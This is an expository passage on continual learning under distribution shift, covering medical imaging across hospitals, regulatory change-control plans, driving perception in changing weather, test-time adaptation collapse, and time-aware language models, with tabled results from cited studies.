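A shift in a model's inputs can also be a false alarm, because it doesn't always increase the model's error. Vela and colleagues found models whose error stayed almost flat for years despite a downward drift in patient data and large seasonal changes in the weather. Retraining these models at every shift would have wasted effort.

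Some systems try to adapt without labels, but an operator still needs labels to find out whether accuracy has fallen, though a modest number can be enough. If people check a random sample of 400 recent answers and find 85% correct, the true accuracy is probably within about 3.5 percentage points of that. A sample this size would reveal most of the larger drops in Wild-Time, but it could easily miss the 4-point drop on satellite images.

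## Medical models that move between hospitals

Lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, can look quite different in images from different hospitals. Laboratories stain slides differently and use different scanners, and some take samples from blood and others from bone marrow. A model that moves between laboratories has to recognize the same cell types as the images change, so the problem is domain-incremental. *Dual-Alignment Knowledge Retention for Continual Medical Image Segmentation* (2025), which concerns outlining organs in scans, calls this kind of learning "cross-domain" and distinguishes it from learning to outline new organs.

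*Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning* (Kumari, Bozorgpour and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from four datasets. The model always chooses among monocytes, eosinophils and lymphocytes.

| Dataset | Sample | Scanner | Training images | Share showing eosinophils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBC | Blood | CellaVision DM96 | 5,601 | 55% |
| LMU | Blood | Precipoint M8 | 6,000 | 6% |
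| MLL | Bone marrow | Zeiss Axio Imager Z2 | 15,823 | 37% |
| UKA | Bone marrow | Leica Aperio VERSA 200 | 592 | 21% |

The last column shows that there is also label shift between the datasets. The patients differ too. PBC contains normal blood cells, MLL comes from a leukaemia laboratory, and the UKA images come from only six patients in Aachen. If hospitals also follow different rules for diagnosing the same image, there is concept shift as well.

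### Why the first hospital still matters

The first hospital keeps using the model after the developer adapts it to the second hospital. If both receive the adapted version, forgetting leads to wrong results for the first hospital's patients.

The first hospital could keep the old version. This prevents forgetting, and it is often practical because a hospital knows which scanner it uses. But the developer has to test and monitor a growing number of versions. A small hospital may also have too few images to train a good model of its own.

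Retraining on everyone's images would avoid both problems, but the developer may not have the old ones. *FGCARL* (2026) notes that past patient data may be inaccessible across institutions or subject to strict privacy rules. *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* adds that medical images are often stored on dedicated servers, which makes it hard to shuffle several datasets together. Hospitals usually keep medical records for years, so the images may still exist even when the developer can't train on them.

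In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own images and shares only the resulting changes to the model. *UniPrompt-CL* (Oh and Shin, 2025) points out that this requires all the hospitals to take part in the same training process. If hospitals join years apart and the early ones drop out, the model can still forget what it learned from them.

### Replaying summaries instead of images

Kumari and colleagues replay artificial examples instead of patients' images. A frozen pretrained network turns each cell image into a list of features. After training on a dataset, the computer sorts these lists into ten clusters and stores only the centre of each, so four datasets leave 40 centres. To imitate old data, it picks a stored centre and adds random noise. The previous version of the classifier labels the result, and such examples make up half of every later training batch. The loss also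 includes distillation:

loss = (1 − α) × error on the labels + α × difference from the previous version's answers.

The table gives final average accuracy, in per cent, over four orders of the datasets. ResNet50 learned its features from ordinary photographs, while UNI learned them from medical slides.

| Method | ResNet50 | UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 60.2 | 80.3 |
| EWC | 61.8 | 80.9 |
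| LwF | 58.1 | 82.8 |
| Replay of 40 stored images | 68.8 | 85.7 |
| Replay of features from a Gaussian mixture | 80.6 | 89.7 |
| Replay from stored centres, with distillation | 77.9 | 90.5 |
| Joint training | 87.9 | 92.8 |

With UNI, the new method closed 81% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training. Its lead over the Gaussian mixture, an earlier way of generating features, is too small to show which is better. Both beat replay of real images, but replay could store only 40 images.

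Training changed only five small layers on top of the frozen pretrained networks. Even so, fine-tuning with UNI lost an average of 17 points on earlier datasets, compared with 3 for the new method. Good medical features therefore reduce forgetting but don't prevent it. For three of the four pretrained networks, fine-tuning did best when blood and bone marrow datasets alternated, probably because each kind of sample appeared again later in training.

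The comparison is somewhat unfair to EWC and LwF because Kumari and colleagues tuned α for their own method but set the strength of those two penalties to 1, following earlier work.

Storing cluster centres instead of images doesn't guarantee privacy either. If an unusual cell formed a cluster by itself, the cluster's centre would be that cell's exact features.

### Twelve methods that store no patient images

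The 2023 study *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* tested how well a model could learn new diseases without stored images. It compared twelve methods on three datasets and ran each experiment three times. All the tests were class-incremental, which the study describes as the most clinically relevant scenario.

The main dataset contains 108,309 training images from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina. The model learned its four classes in three stages:

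1. Healthy retinas (47% of the images) and abnormal blood vessels beneath the retina (34%).
2. Swelling caused by diabetes (10%).
3. Drusen, which are small deposits under the retina (8%).

The second dataset, PathMNIST, has 89,996 training images of colon tissue in nine classes. The classes arrived three at a time. CIFAR-10, a dataset of ordinary photographs, served as a non-medical comparison.

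The table shows the final accuracy (%) of some of the methods. Gradient projection memory (GPM) restricts the direction of each training step to protect earlier learning. Efficient feature transformation (EFT) adds a small set of weights for each stage and predicts the stage of each image at test time.

| Method | OCT, stage 1 | OCT, stage 2 | OCT, stage 3 | OCT, average | PathMNIST, average | CIFAR-10, average |
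|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 33.3 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| EWC | 0.0 | 0.1 | 94.5 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 32.5 |
| LwF | 0.5 | 39.3 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 25.2 | 32.9 |
| SI | 63.3 | 14.5 | 52.9 | 43.6 | 32.4 | 28.5 |
| GPM | 90.7 | 1.7 | 31.1 | 41.2 | 39.5 | 36.5 |
| EFT | 61.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 43.2 | 66.8 | 60.7 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 10.5 | 78.4 | 97.1 | 62.0 | 35.2 | 64.7 |
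| Joint training | 99.5 | 97.5 | 75.3 | 90.8 | 89.3 | 88.0 |

Brain-inspired replay had the best average accuracy on the OCT scans, but after the last stage it correctly classified only 10.5% of the images from the first stage, whose two classes make up more than four-fifths of the training data. The average understates this failure because it weights each stage equally, although the first stage has twice as many test images as each of the others. If all 1,000 test images count equally, brain-inspired replay scores 49% and GPM scores 54%, but GPM almost never recognised diabetic swelling. No method was close to accurate enough for clinical use.

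The best method also depended on the dataset. EFT performed best on colon tissue, where brain-inspired replay did little better than fine-tuning. The study suggests that colon-tissue classes from different stages look too much alike.

These results don't show what happens when a model moves to a new hospital, because the diagnoses changed between stages but the images came from the same source. The 29-point gap between brain-inspired replay and joint training on OCT scans is mostly due to the difficulty of learning to separate diseases that never appeared in the same training stage. In the white-blood-cell study, where the diagnoses stayed fixed, the gap between the new method and joint training was 2 points with UNI and 10 with ResNet50.

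*Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* also overstates two claims. It describes joint training as impossible in practice because storing images would violate privacy, but a hospital may be able to retrain on scans it lawfully holds. It also argues that continual learning needs no further privacy protection because the knowledge is in the weights, but weights can carry traces of deleted images.

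More recent class-incremental results are much better. *Continual Learning for Histopathology Image Classification in Class-Incremental Learning* reported in 2026 that a method that uses learned prompts and stores no images reached 89.0% on tissue slides. A replay method with stored images reached 94.8%, but it took almost 18 hours to train, compared with 55 minutes for the prompt method, and used seven times as much memory.

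### Accuracy at the first site after each update

Oh and Shin simulated a model that moves between three hospitals, using public collections of retinal photographs called APTOS, DDR and DRD. The model grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. They merged the original five grades into three: healthy, non-proliferative and proliferative (the advanced stage).

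The method, UniPrompt-CL, uses a frozen vision transformer and one collection of 500 learned prompts, which several layers share. Earlier methods often keep separate prompts for each layer. For each new dataset, UniPrompt-CL freezes the existing prompts and adds 100 more. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of OS-Prompt++, an earlier prompt method.

| Method | Just trained on | APTOS | DDR | DRD |
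|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPrompt-CL | APTOS | 90.1 | 60.1 | 45.3 |
| UniPrompt-CL | DDR | 86.6 | 87.8 | 63.6 |
| UniPrompt-CL | DRD | 84.9 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| OS-Prompt++ | APTOS | 86.8 | 56.5 | 40.9 |
| OS-Prompt++ | DDR | 70.7 | 79.7 | 50.8 |
| OS-Prompt++ | DRD | 74.3 | 69.7 | 62.3 |

With UniPrompt-CL, accuracy at the first site fell from 90.1% to 86.6% after training on the second dataset, and to 84.9% after training on the third. With OS-Prompt++, it fell by 16 points after the second dataset and recovered almost 4 points after the third.

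The two methods used different pretrained networks in this test. When Oh and Shin gave them the same network, OS-Prompt++ still forgot more, losing an average of 12.5 points on earlier datasets compared with 7.9 for UniPrompt-CL. Their main comparison includes neither a fine-tuning baseline nor joint training, so it's hard to say how much of the avoidable forgetting either method prevented.

Oh and Shin suggest that sharing prompts between layers helped because the medical photographs were fairly uniform. On DomainNet, where the domains differ much more, sharing increased forgetting by 3 points.

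Overall accuracy can also hide serious errors. After the last update, a method called DualPrompt scored 60% on DRD, but about 60% of DRD's training images are non-proliferative. If the test images have a similar mix, a model could get the same score by always answering "non-proliferative". DualPrompt's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights each grade equally, was only 0.26, compared with about 0.25 for giving that one answer every time. Oh and Shin acknowledge that the number of severe cases a model detects matters most for patients, but they don't report it.

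### Shortcut learning

A model can fail at a new hospital without having forgotten anything. One cause is *shortcut learning*, in which the model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in its training data but has no medical connection to it.

In an invented example, hospital A uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to walk, and the machine prints a small mark on each image. Of 100 patients with pneumonia, 80 have the mark, compared with 10 of 100 patients without pneumonia. A model that predicts pneumonia whenever the mark is present correctly classifies 80 + 90 = 170 of the 200 patients, or 85%. Hospital B uses the portable machine for 30% of patients, whether or not they have pneumonia. With 100 patients of each kind there, the same model correctly classifies 30 + 70 = 100 of the 200, no better than guessing.

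A complete image has the same correct diagnosis at either hospital, so this is covariate shift. But the model uses only the mark, and the relation between the mark and the disease has changed.

Forgetting can only happen after an update, but the shortcut causes errors at hospital B before any update, while accuracy at hospital A stays high. A study should therefore test the original model at every hospital before retraining it. In the retinopathy experiment, UniPrompt-CL scored 90.1% on APTOS but 60.1% on DDR before it had trained on any DDR images, so forgetting can't explain the gap. The two datasets contain nearly the same mix of grades, so label shift probably isn't the cause either.

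A model can also do poorly at a new site because the camera is unfamiliar or the doctors grade differently, so poor accuracy there doesn't prove that it uses a shortcut. To test for one, a researcher can cover the suspected mark, or add it to other images, and see whether the model's answers change. The researcher can also check the model's accuracy on patients for whom the mark suggests the wrong diagnosis. At hospital A, the model above misses all 20 pneumonia patients without a mark, despite its 85% accuracy overall.

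An update can make the two problems hard to separate. Suppose training at hospital B leads the model to base its predictions on the lungs, and it now correctly classifies 80% of every group of patients at both hospitals. Its accuracy at hospital A has dropped from 85% to 80%, which backward transfer counts as forgetting. But the model has become more reliable, because it now detects 16 of the 20 patients it used to miss. Conversely, a method that reproduces the old model's predictions may score well on forgetting because it has preserved the shortcut.

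Joint training doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. If 40% of patients at one hospital have a disease and 5% at another, anything that identifies the hospital also helps to predict the disease. A model trained on data from both could rely on these hospital-specific clues and still score well on new patients from those two hospitals. Testing it at a third hospital, whose data wasn't used in training, is a better check.

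### Changing a model after approval

A manufacturer that changes an approved medical device may have to submit it to the regulator again. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission in advance for specified changes to a device that uses AI. The current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dates from August 2025 and replaced a December 2024 version.

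The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. As Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

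For a retinopathy model, a plan might allow retraining for a new camera, set out how the manufacturer will test the new version, and assess the risk that it will do worse on images from existing cameras.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a "high-risk" AI system. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after reaching the market. A change to such a system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. In the European Commission's *Recital 128*, "learning" means automatically adapting how the system works.

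A developer who retrains a model once a year and releases a new version may not fit that description. But the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment, so under either rule the provider has to decide in advance what may change.

These rules don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It left Article 43(4) unchanged. According to Osborne Clarke, a separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

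Models already on the market when the requirements take effect will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Cooley, a law firm, explains that the exemption covers an entire product type and model, so a manufacturer can keep selling new units. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining for a new hospital would count as a significant design change.

#### Evidence about old and new patients

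The FDA's summary of its guidance calls for validation and an assessment of each change's impact, but doesn't prescribe separate results for old and new patient groups. The manufacturer proposes the tests and the FDA judges them. The AI Act is more specific about groups. It requires data that represent the people a system is meant for and take account of where it will be used, and documentation that states the system's accuracy for specific groups of those people. However, Article 43(4) doesn't explicitly require a provider to retest the model at the first hospital after every update.

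A limit on the loss of overall accuracy would be a weak safeguard. In DRD, about 5% of the training images show the proliferative stage, so a model that missed every such case would lose at most 5 points of accuracy. Measuring how well a model detects proliferative cases also takes many images. A test set of 1,000 images with the same mix would contain about 49 such cases. If the model detected 90% of them, its true detection rate could still be about 8 points higher or lower.

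A developer who trains a model without old images still needs them to test it. The first hospital can run the new version on its own labelled scans and send back only the scores, broken down by patient group and severity, so the images stay on site.

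## Driving in changing weather

A car can drive from sunshine through rain into fog within an hour and be back in sunshine by evening. Its vision system must detect the same pedestrians, vehicles and road markings throughout, so the shift is domain-incremental. The domains recur and blend into each other, as when drizzle gradually becomes rain, and nobody labels the images while the car is driving.

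Driving studies mostly test object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, and segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class, such as road or pedestrian. The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union, averaged over the classes. For each class, it is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct labels assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the model marks 100, of which 80 are right, the score is 80 / 120, or about 67%.

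### Learning one kind of weather after another

In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*, Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025) first trained a segmentation network on Cityscapes, which has 2,975 training images of streets in clear daylight. They then trained it on 1,600 images from ACDC, which has the same 19 classes but shows fog, rain, snow and night. Fine-tuning on ACDC lowered the network's Cityscapes score by about a third, from 61.5% to 41.6%. Joint training on both datasets reached 62.0% on Cityscapes and 61.4% on ACDC, so a single network can handle both clear and adverse conditions.

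Replay did well on Split MNIST but made forgetting worse here. Instead of storing old images, Muralidhara and colleagues generated 2,975 artificial street scenes and had the old network label them. The score on Cityscapes fell to 29.9%. Some of the generated scenes looked unrealistic and received wrong labels, so the new network trained on errors. The comparison doesn't include replay of real stored images, which might have done much better.

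The proposed method, Progressive Semantic Segmentation (PSS), trains a separate network for each condition and predicts the condition at test time. It does this with autoencoders, small networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on foggy images reconstructs foggy images best, so PSS picks the condition whose autoencoder has the smallest error. This distinguished Cityscapes images from ACDC images every time.

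A finer test used SHIFT, a large synthetic dataset for studying changing driving conditions. The table shows scores in per cent after training on all five conditions.

| Method | Clear day | Night | Fog | Rain | Overcast day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, condition known | 83.6 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| Fine-tuning baseline | 74.8 | 29.5 | 55.9 | 72.6 | 84.2 |
| PSS | 83.3 | 77.8 | 79.4 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
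| Joint training | 84.2 | 78.4 | 81.1 | 84.6 | 84.5 |

The fine-tuned network scored 48 points lower at night than a network trained only on night images, but only 9 points lower on clear days. It appears to have trained on overcast days last, and these look much more like clear days than like night. How much a network forgets therefore depends heavily on what it learns afterwards.

PSS identified the condition correctly for only 77% of the SHIFT images, yet it scored about as well as separate networks that were given the condition. Errors do little harm when two conditions look alike, so weather that falls between two categories should also be less of a problem. The number of networks is a bigger problem, because five kinds of weather, two levels of light and three cities would make 30 combinations. Muralidhara and colleagues acknowledge that covering every combination isn't practical.

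PSS also needs training images sorted by condition, so it doesn't suit task-free learning. *Continual Object Detection* (Menezes, de Moura and colleagues, 2022) describes task-free learning as the most challenging setting.

#### When other weather helps

*MILE* (Muralidhara, Stricker and Schuster, 2026) splits ACDC into its four conditions and trains on them one at a time. The method freezes a pretrained network and adds a low-rank correction for each condition, about 5% of the network's size. At test time, it chooses the condition whose average image features are most similar to the new image's.

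| Method | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, condition known | 71.8 | 60.1 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 47.9 | 59.5 |
| Fine-tuning baseline | 63.3 | 65.4 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 50.9 | 58.9 |
| EWC | 65.5 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 56.0 | 48.4 | 59.2 |
| MILE | 71.2 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 65.2 | 50.0 | 64.1 |
| Joint training | 72.3 | 75.7 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 52.2 | 66.9 |

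After training on three further conditions, the fine-tuned network still scored 5 points higher on fog than a network trained only on fog. ACDC has only about 400 training images per condition, so a network gains a lot from training on the same objects in other weather. Separate networks are therefore a weak baseline here, and a network can beat them even after forgetting a good deal. On average, EWC closed 4% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training, and MILE closed 66%.

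Changing the location gave a different result. Muralidhara and colleagues trained on Cityscapes, then the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset, then the Indian Driving Dataset. With fine-tuning, the score on Cityscapes fell from 71.8% to 63.4% and then to 55.5%, and earlier training didn't improve the scores on the new locations. Even joint training averaged 64.6%, below MILE (66.9%) and separate networks (68.7%). The researchers suggest that streets on different continents differ too much for one network of this size to handle.

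The Indian dataset also has classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as auto-rickshaws. Muralidhara and colleagues merged its 26 classes into the 19 of Cityscapes for this test, but a car used in India would encounter these new classes in addition to unfamiliar streets.

*CLoRA* (Muralidhara, Stricker and Schuster, 2025) tested a mixture of this kind by teaching a network 14 classes on Cityscapes and then five more on ACDC images. The method trains one shared low-rank correction and uses the previous network's outputs to limit forgetting. It scored 39.8% over all 19 classes, compared with 54.3% when every image came from Cityscapes. On the five added classes, the scores were 16.9% and 36.1%, respectively. ACDC images are harder to segment in any case, and the mixed test has no joint-training result, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from forgetting.

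### Fog and rain without labels

All these experiments used labelled images of every condition. In *Brain-Inspired Domain-Incremental Adaptive Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2022) trained an object detector with labels only for clear weather. The second and third domains were Cityscapes images with synthetic fog and synthetic rain, so the streets and objects stayed the same.

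The detector adapts by training against a second network, which learns to classify images as clear or foggy from the detector's internal features. The detector trains to make this classification impossible, so it has to rely on features that look the same in both conditions.

Liang and colleagues used *pseudo-labels*, which are a model's own confident predictions treated as correct answers, to keep a detector from forgetting fog while it adapted to rain. The detector labelled the foggy images and trained on them again, joined side by side with clear images that had real labels. The scores below are mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

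| Method | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images only | 26.8 | 28.8 |
| Adapted to fog | 37.1 | – |
| Then fine-tuned on rain | 34.0 | 37.7 |
| Then adapted to rain with pseudo-labels for fog | 36.1 | 38.5 |
| The same detector, fine-tuned with real labels for fog | 40.4 | 42.0 |

Forgetting was mild, and probably milder than the table suggests. The fine-tuned detector's published scores for the eight object classes in fog average 35.0, not 34.0, which would make the loss 2.1 points instead of 3.1. In rain, the detector from Liang and colleagues leads entirely because of trucks, where it scored 19.0 and the fine-tuned one scored 8.4. Fine-tuning did slightly better on the other seven classes together. Real labels for the foggy images made more difference than the choice between these methods.

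### Adjusting the model while it is in use

Liang and colleagues' detector adapts before it is deployed. In *test-time adaptation*, a model keeps adapting as new images arrive, without labels and usually without its original training data.

The simplest form changes only a rescaling step called batch normalisation, which many image networks apply to each feature x:

y = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the feature's average and spread, and γ and β are learned weights. Fog lowers an image's contrast, which makes many features vary less than they did in training. Recalculating μ and σ from the current batch of images restores the features' usual range.

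A method called Tent also trains γ and β to make the network's predictions more confident. It lowers their entropy, H = −Σ p(k) log p(k), the measure of uncertainty that Farquhar and Gal used on permuted MNIST. Confident predictions are usually more accurate, so Tent often improves accuracy at first.

CoTTA, another method, makes predictions more consistent. It keeps two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher. The teacher predicts the content of altered versions of an image, and the student trains to match those predictions. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's:

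new teacher = b × old teacher + (1 − b) × student, with b usually 0.999.

### How errors feed back

Suppose a network classifies an image of a truck in fog and gives "bus" a probability of 0.6 and "truck" 0.4. The entropy H of this prediction is 0.67. Gradient descent on the entropy raises the score of any class whose probability is above exp(−H), here 0.51, and lowers the others, so it pushes the network towards "bus". When the probability of "bus" reaches 0.9, the loss has fallen by about half, to 0.33, even though the prediction is more wrong.

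The same γ and β apply to every image, so this step can also make the network more likely to mistake the next truck for a bus. The network then trains on that mistake too. The loss doesn't prevent this, because a network that answers "bus" with certainty for every image has zero entropy, the lowest possible. In real collapses, the network similarly gives the same few answers to all inputs.

Averaging only delays the problem. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) splits each change in the student into the step that correct labels would have produced and an error caused by the teacher's wrong predictions. The teacher absorbs part of that error and makes worse predictions for the next batch. Meanwhile, the original weights' share of the teacher shrinks to bⁿ after n steps. For b = 0.999, that is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7%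 after 5,000.

### Collapse on long streams

Short tests can miss this decline. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images per run. Each image is an ordinary photograph with two artificial distortions, such as motion blur and random noise. One distortion gradually fades as the other gets stronger, much as fog might give way to rain. The mixture is chosen so that a network that never adapts has about the same accuracy throughout, so a steady fall in an adapting network's accuracy must come from the adaptation.

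Press and colleagues say a method has collapsed if it becomes less accurate than the original network. Their own method, RDumb, adapts the network but restores its original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The short test has 750,000 images and switches abruptly between distortions.

| Method | Short test | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
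|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recalculating μ and σ only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA resembles Tent but skips images the network is very uncertain about and images whose predictions resemble its average past prediction. It did well on the short test but fell to 1.1% on the medium version of CCC. EATA adds a penalty like EWC's for moving away from the original weights, and it avoided collapse with this network. But with a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium version, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted transformer and 50.2% for RDumb.

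RDumb is ETA with resets, and resetting loses little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly. On distortions set aside for tuning, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then slowly declined. RDumb's accuracy varied only from 46.0% to 46.7% when the reset interval ranged from 500 to 2,000 steps. However, on the hard version of CCC, one of the nine types of network that Press and colleagues tried scored lower with RDumb (8.0%) than without adaptation (9.3%).

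A camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce 7.5 million in about 208 hours, so a car could record that many within weeks. However, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and CCC contains no driving scenes. It shows that these methods can collapse, but not how soon a driving system would. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) describes tests closer to real driving. It adapts a network trained on clear days to ACDC's four conditions in turn, without labels, and also uses SHIFT sequences in which the conditions change gradually, for example from day to night.

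### When to reset, and how much

A fixed schedule can reset a network that is working well or leave a failing one running. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the network when its predictions drift, and reports accuracy 2 to 3 percentage points above RDumb's on the medium version of CCC. Each run had one million images, so the results are weaker evidence of how the method performs on very long streams.

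A full reset also discards everything the network has learned about conditions that may return. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, try to keep some of it. They average the network's scores over a batch, turn the averages into probabilities and calculate

C = Σ p(k) log p(k).

C measures how concentrated the network's predictions are on a few classes. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from −6.9, when all are equally likely, to 0, when the network always gives the same answer. When C rises above its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. If the rise is larger, it also resets earlier layers. A penalty like EWC's then pulls important weights towards their values from earlier adaptation.

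Lim and colleagues added both kinds of reset to ROID, a method that keeps mixing the original weights into the current ones. In the "irregular" test, each distortion lasts for a random length of time. In the recurring test, the same four distortions return 20 times.

| Method | CCC, medium | CCC, hard | Hard, irregular | Recurring, 1st visit | Recurring, 20th visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 40.5 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 35.3 | 38.0 |
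| With fixed resets | 40.1 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| With adaptive, partial resets | 42.8 | 22.2 | 21.6 | 35.7 | 43.0 |

The recurring test most closely resembles driving a car that meets rain every few days. With fixed resets, the network was no better at the twentieth visit than at the first, while adaptive resets let it gain 7 points. But the gain depends on the data. In a similar test with four domains derived from DomainNet, accuracy with adaptive resets rose only from 46.1% to 46.3%. Lim and colleagues also chose their settings on a small part of the hard version of CCC, where their method's advantage is largest.

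A long motorway drive could cause false alarms, because nearly everything in view is a car and so most predictions are correctly "car". Lim and colleagues say that the running average adjusts to such a stream. In one of their tests, a threshold that allowed more unnecessary resets even improved accuracy.

Sójka and colleagues avoid resets by never updating the teacher. They tested this with CoTTA's consistency loss alone, without its other safeguards. On one pass through 15 distortions, the student scored 27.3% with the usual moving teacher and 28.8% with a frozen one. Over 20 passes, it scored 7.9% with the moving teacher and 31.3% with the frozen one, while the unadapted network scored 18.0%. With full CoTTA, a teacher that moved ten times more slowly than usual beat the frozen one over 20 passes but fell well below it over 100. An engineer who tunes the teacher's speed on a short recording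 could therefore choose a setting that fails later.

Resets and frozen teachers both tie the model to weights from labelled training. This limits the damage from the model's own errors, but it also means a car would still depend on its original training in conditions where that training is badly wrong.

### Updating a car in service

Labels from people would break the feedback loop. In *DIRA*, Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues (2022) describe a system that detects a change in conditions, obtains between 2 and 100 labelled examples and retrains with EWC. Each update starts from the original network, so neither errors nor useful learning can carry over from one update to the next. They tested the system on artificially distorted photographs, not on driving, and note that a vehicle's safety may need to be reassessed after each update.

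## Language models and the passing of time

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. A new politician, disease or programming library needs no new output unit, because the model can spell the name with existing tokens. Training on newer text therefore changes the inputs but not the set of possible outputs, as in domain-incremental learning. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes continual pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new text, as learning from a stream without task labels.

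The scenario depends on what the model has to work out, not only on its fixed vocabulary. When a prompt begins with "Translate into French" or "Summarise", it supplies the task identity, and the correct output for the same paragraph depends on the instruction, so the problem is task-incremental. A dialogue system that has to name one of a growing list of request types faces a class-incremental problem, even though every name is made of tokens already in its vocabulary.

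### Questions whose answers change

The right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes over time. British news from 2012 supports "David Cameron" and news from 2018 supports "Theresa May", so new text brings concept shift along with covariate shift. A model given only the question cannot be right in both years. Stating the year removes the conflict, because "the prime minister in 2012" and "the prime minister in 2018" are different inputs.

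In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested this with T5, a model that fills in missing words. Using news articles from 2010 to 2018, they trained one model without dates, another with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each text, and a set of nine separate models, one per year. To test changing facts, they used sentences such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", each with a year attached. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the right answer.

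| Model | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| Separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Year in the input | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

Asked who led the British government in 2011, the undated model answered "Theresa May", while the dated one correctly answered "David Cameron". Dhingra and colleagues found that the undated model often gave the name that was most prominent over the whole period. Adding the date raised the score on changing facts by only 1.5 points. The gain averaged 2.1 points over all the years in a model with 11 billion weights, and the smallest model showed no gain. A date stops the facts from contradicting each other, but the model still has to memorise every version.

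The dated model was also easier to update. Dhingra and colleagues trained it further on an even mix of 2019 and older news, and after 10,000 steps it matched a model trained from scratch for 300,000 steps on all the years. The undated model also learned the 2019 material, but it got worse on 2010–18 whatever the mixture, because without dates, learning a new fact interferes with the old one.

Using a separate model for each year is like using a separate network for each task in task-incremental learning, with the date as the task identity. *TiMoE* (2025) develops this idea by training one expert for each period. It uses a query's date to switch off all later experts, so the model can draw on everything up to that date.

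Ordinary language models can also use a date in the prompt. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, gave four open models pairs of sentences that differed only in the year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They copied the model's internal state at the end of the person's name from the run with one year into the run with the other. This raised the score of the answer for the copied year and lowered the score of the answer for the original year, while answers for other years barely changed. The year therefore alters how the model represents the person. In later layers, information also passes directly from the year to the last position in the prompt. The experiment covers only questions that the models answered correctly, so it doesn't show how reliably a date selects the right fact. Park, Yoon and colleagues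 (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, traced part of the process to particular attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Disabling these heads impaired recall of time-specific facts but left general question answering intact.

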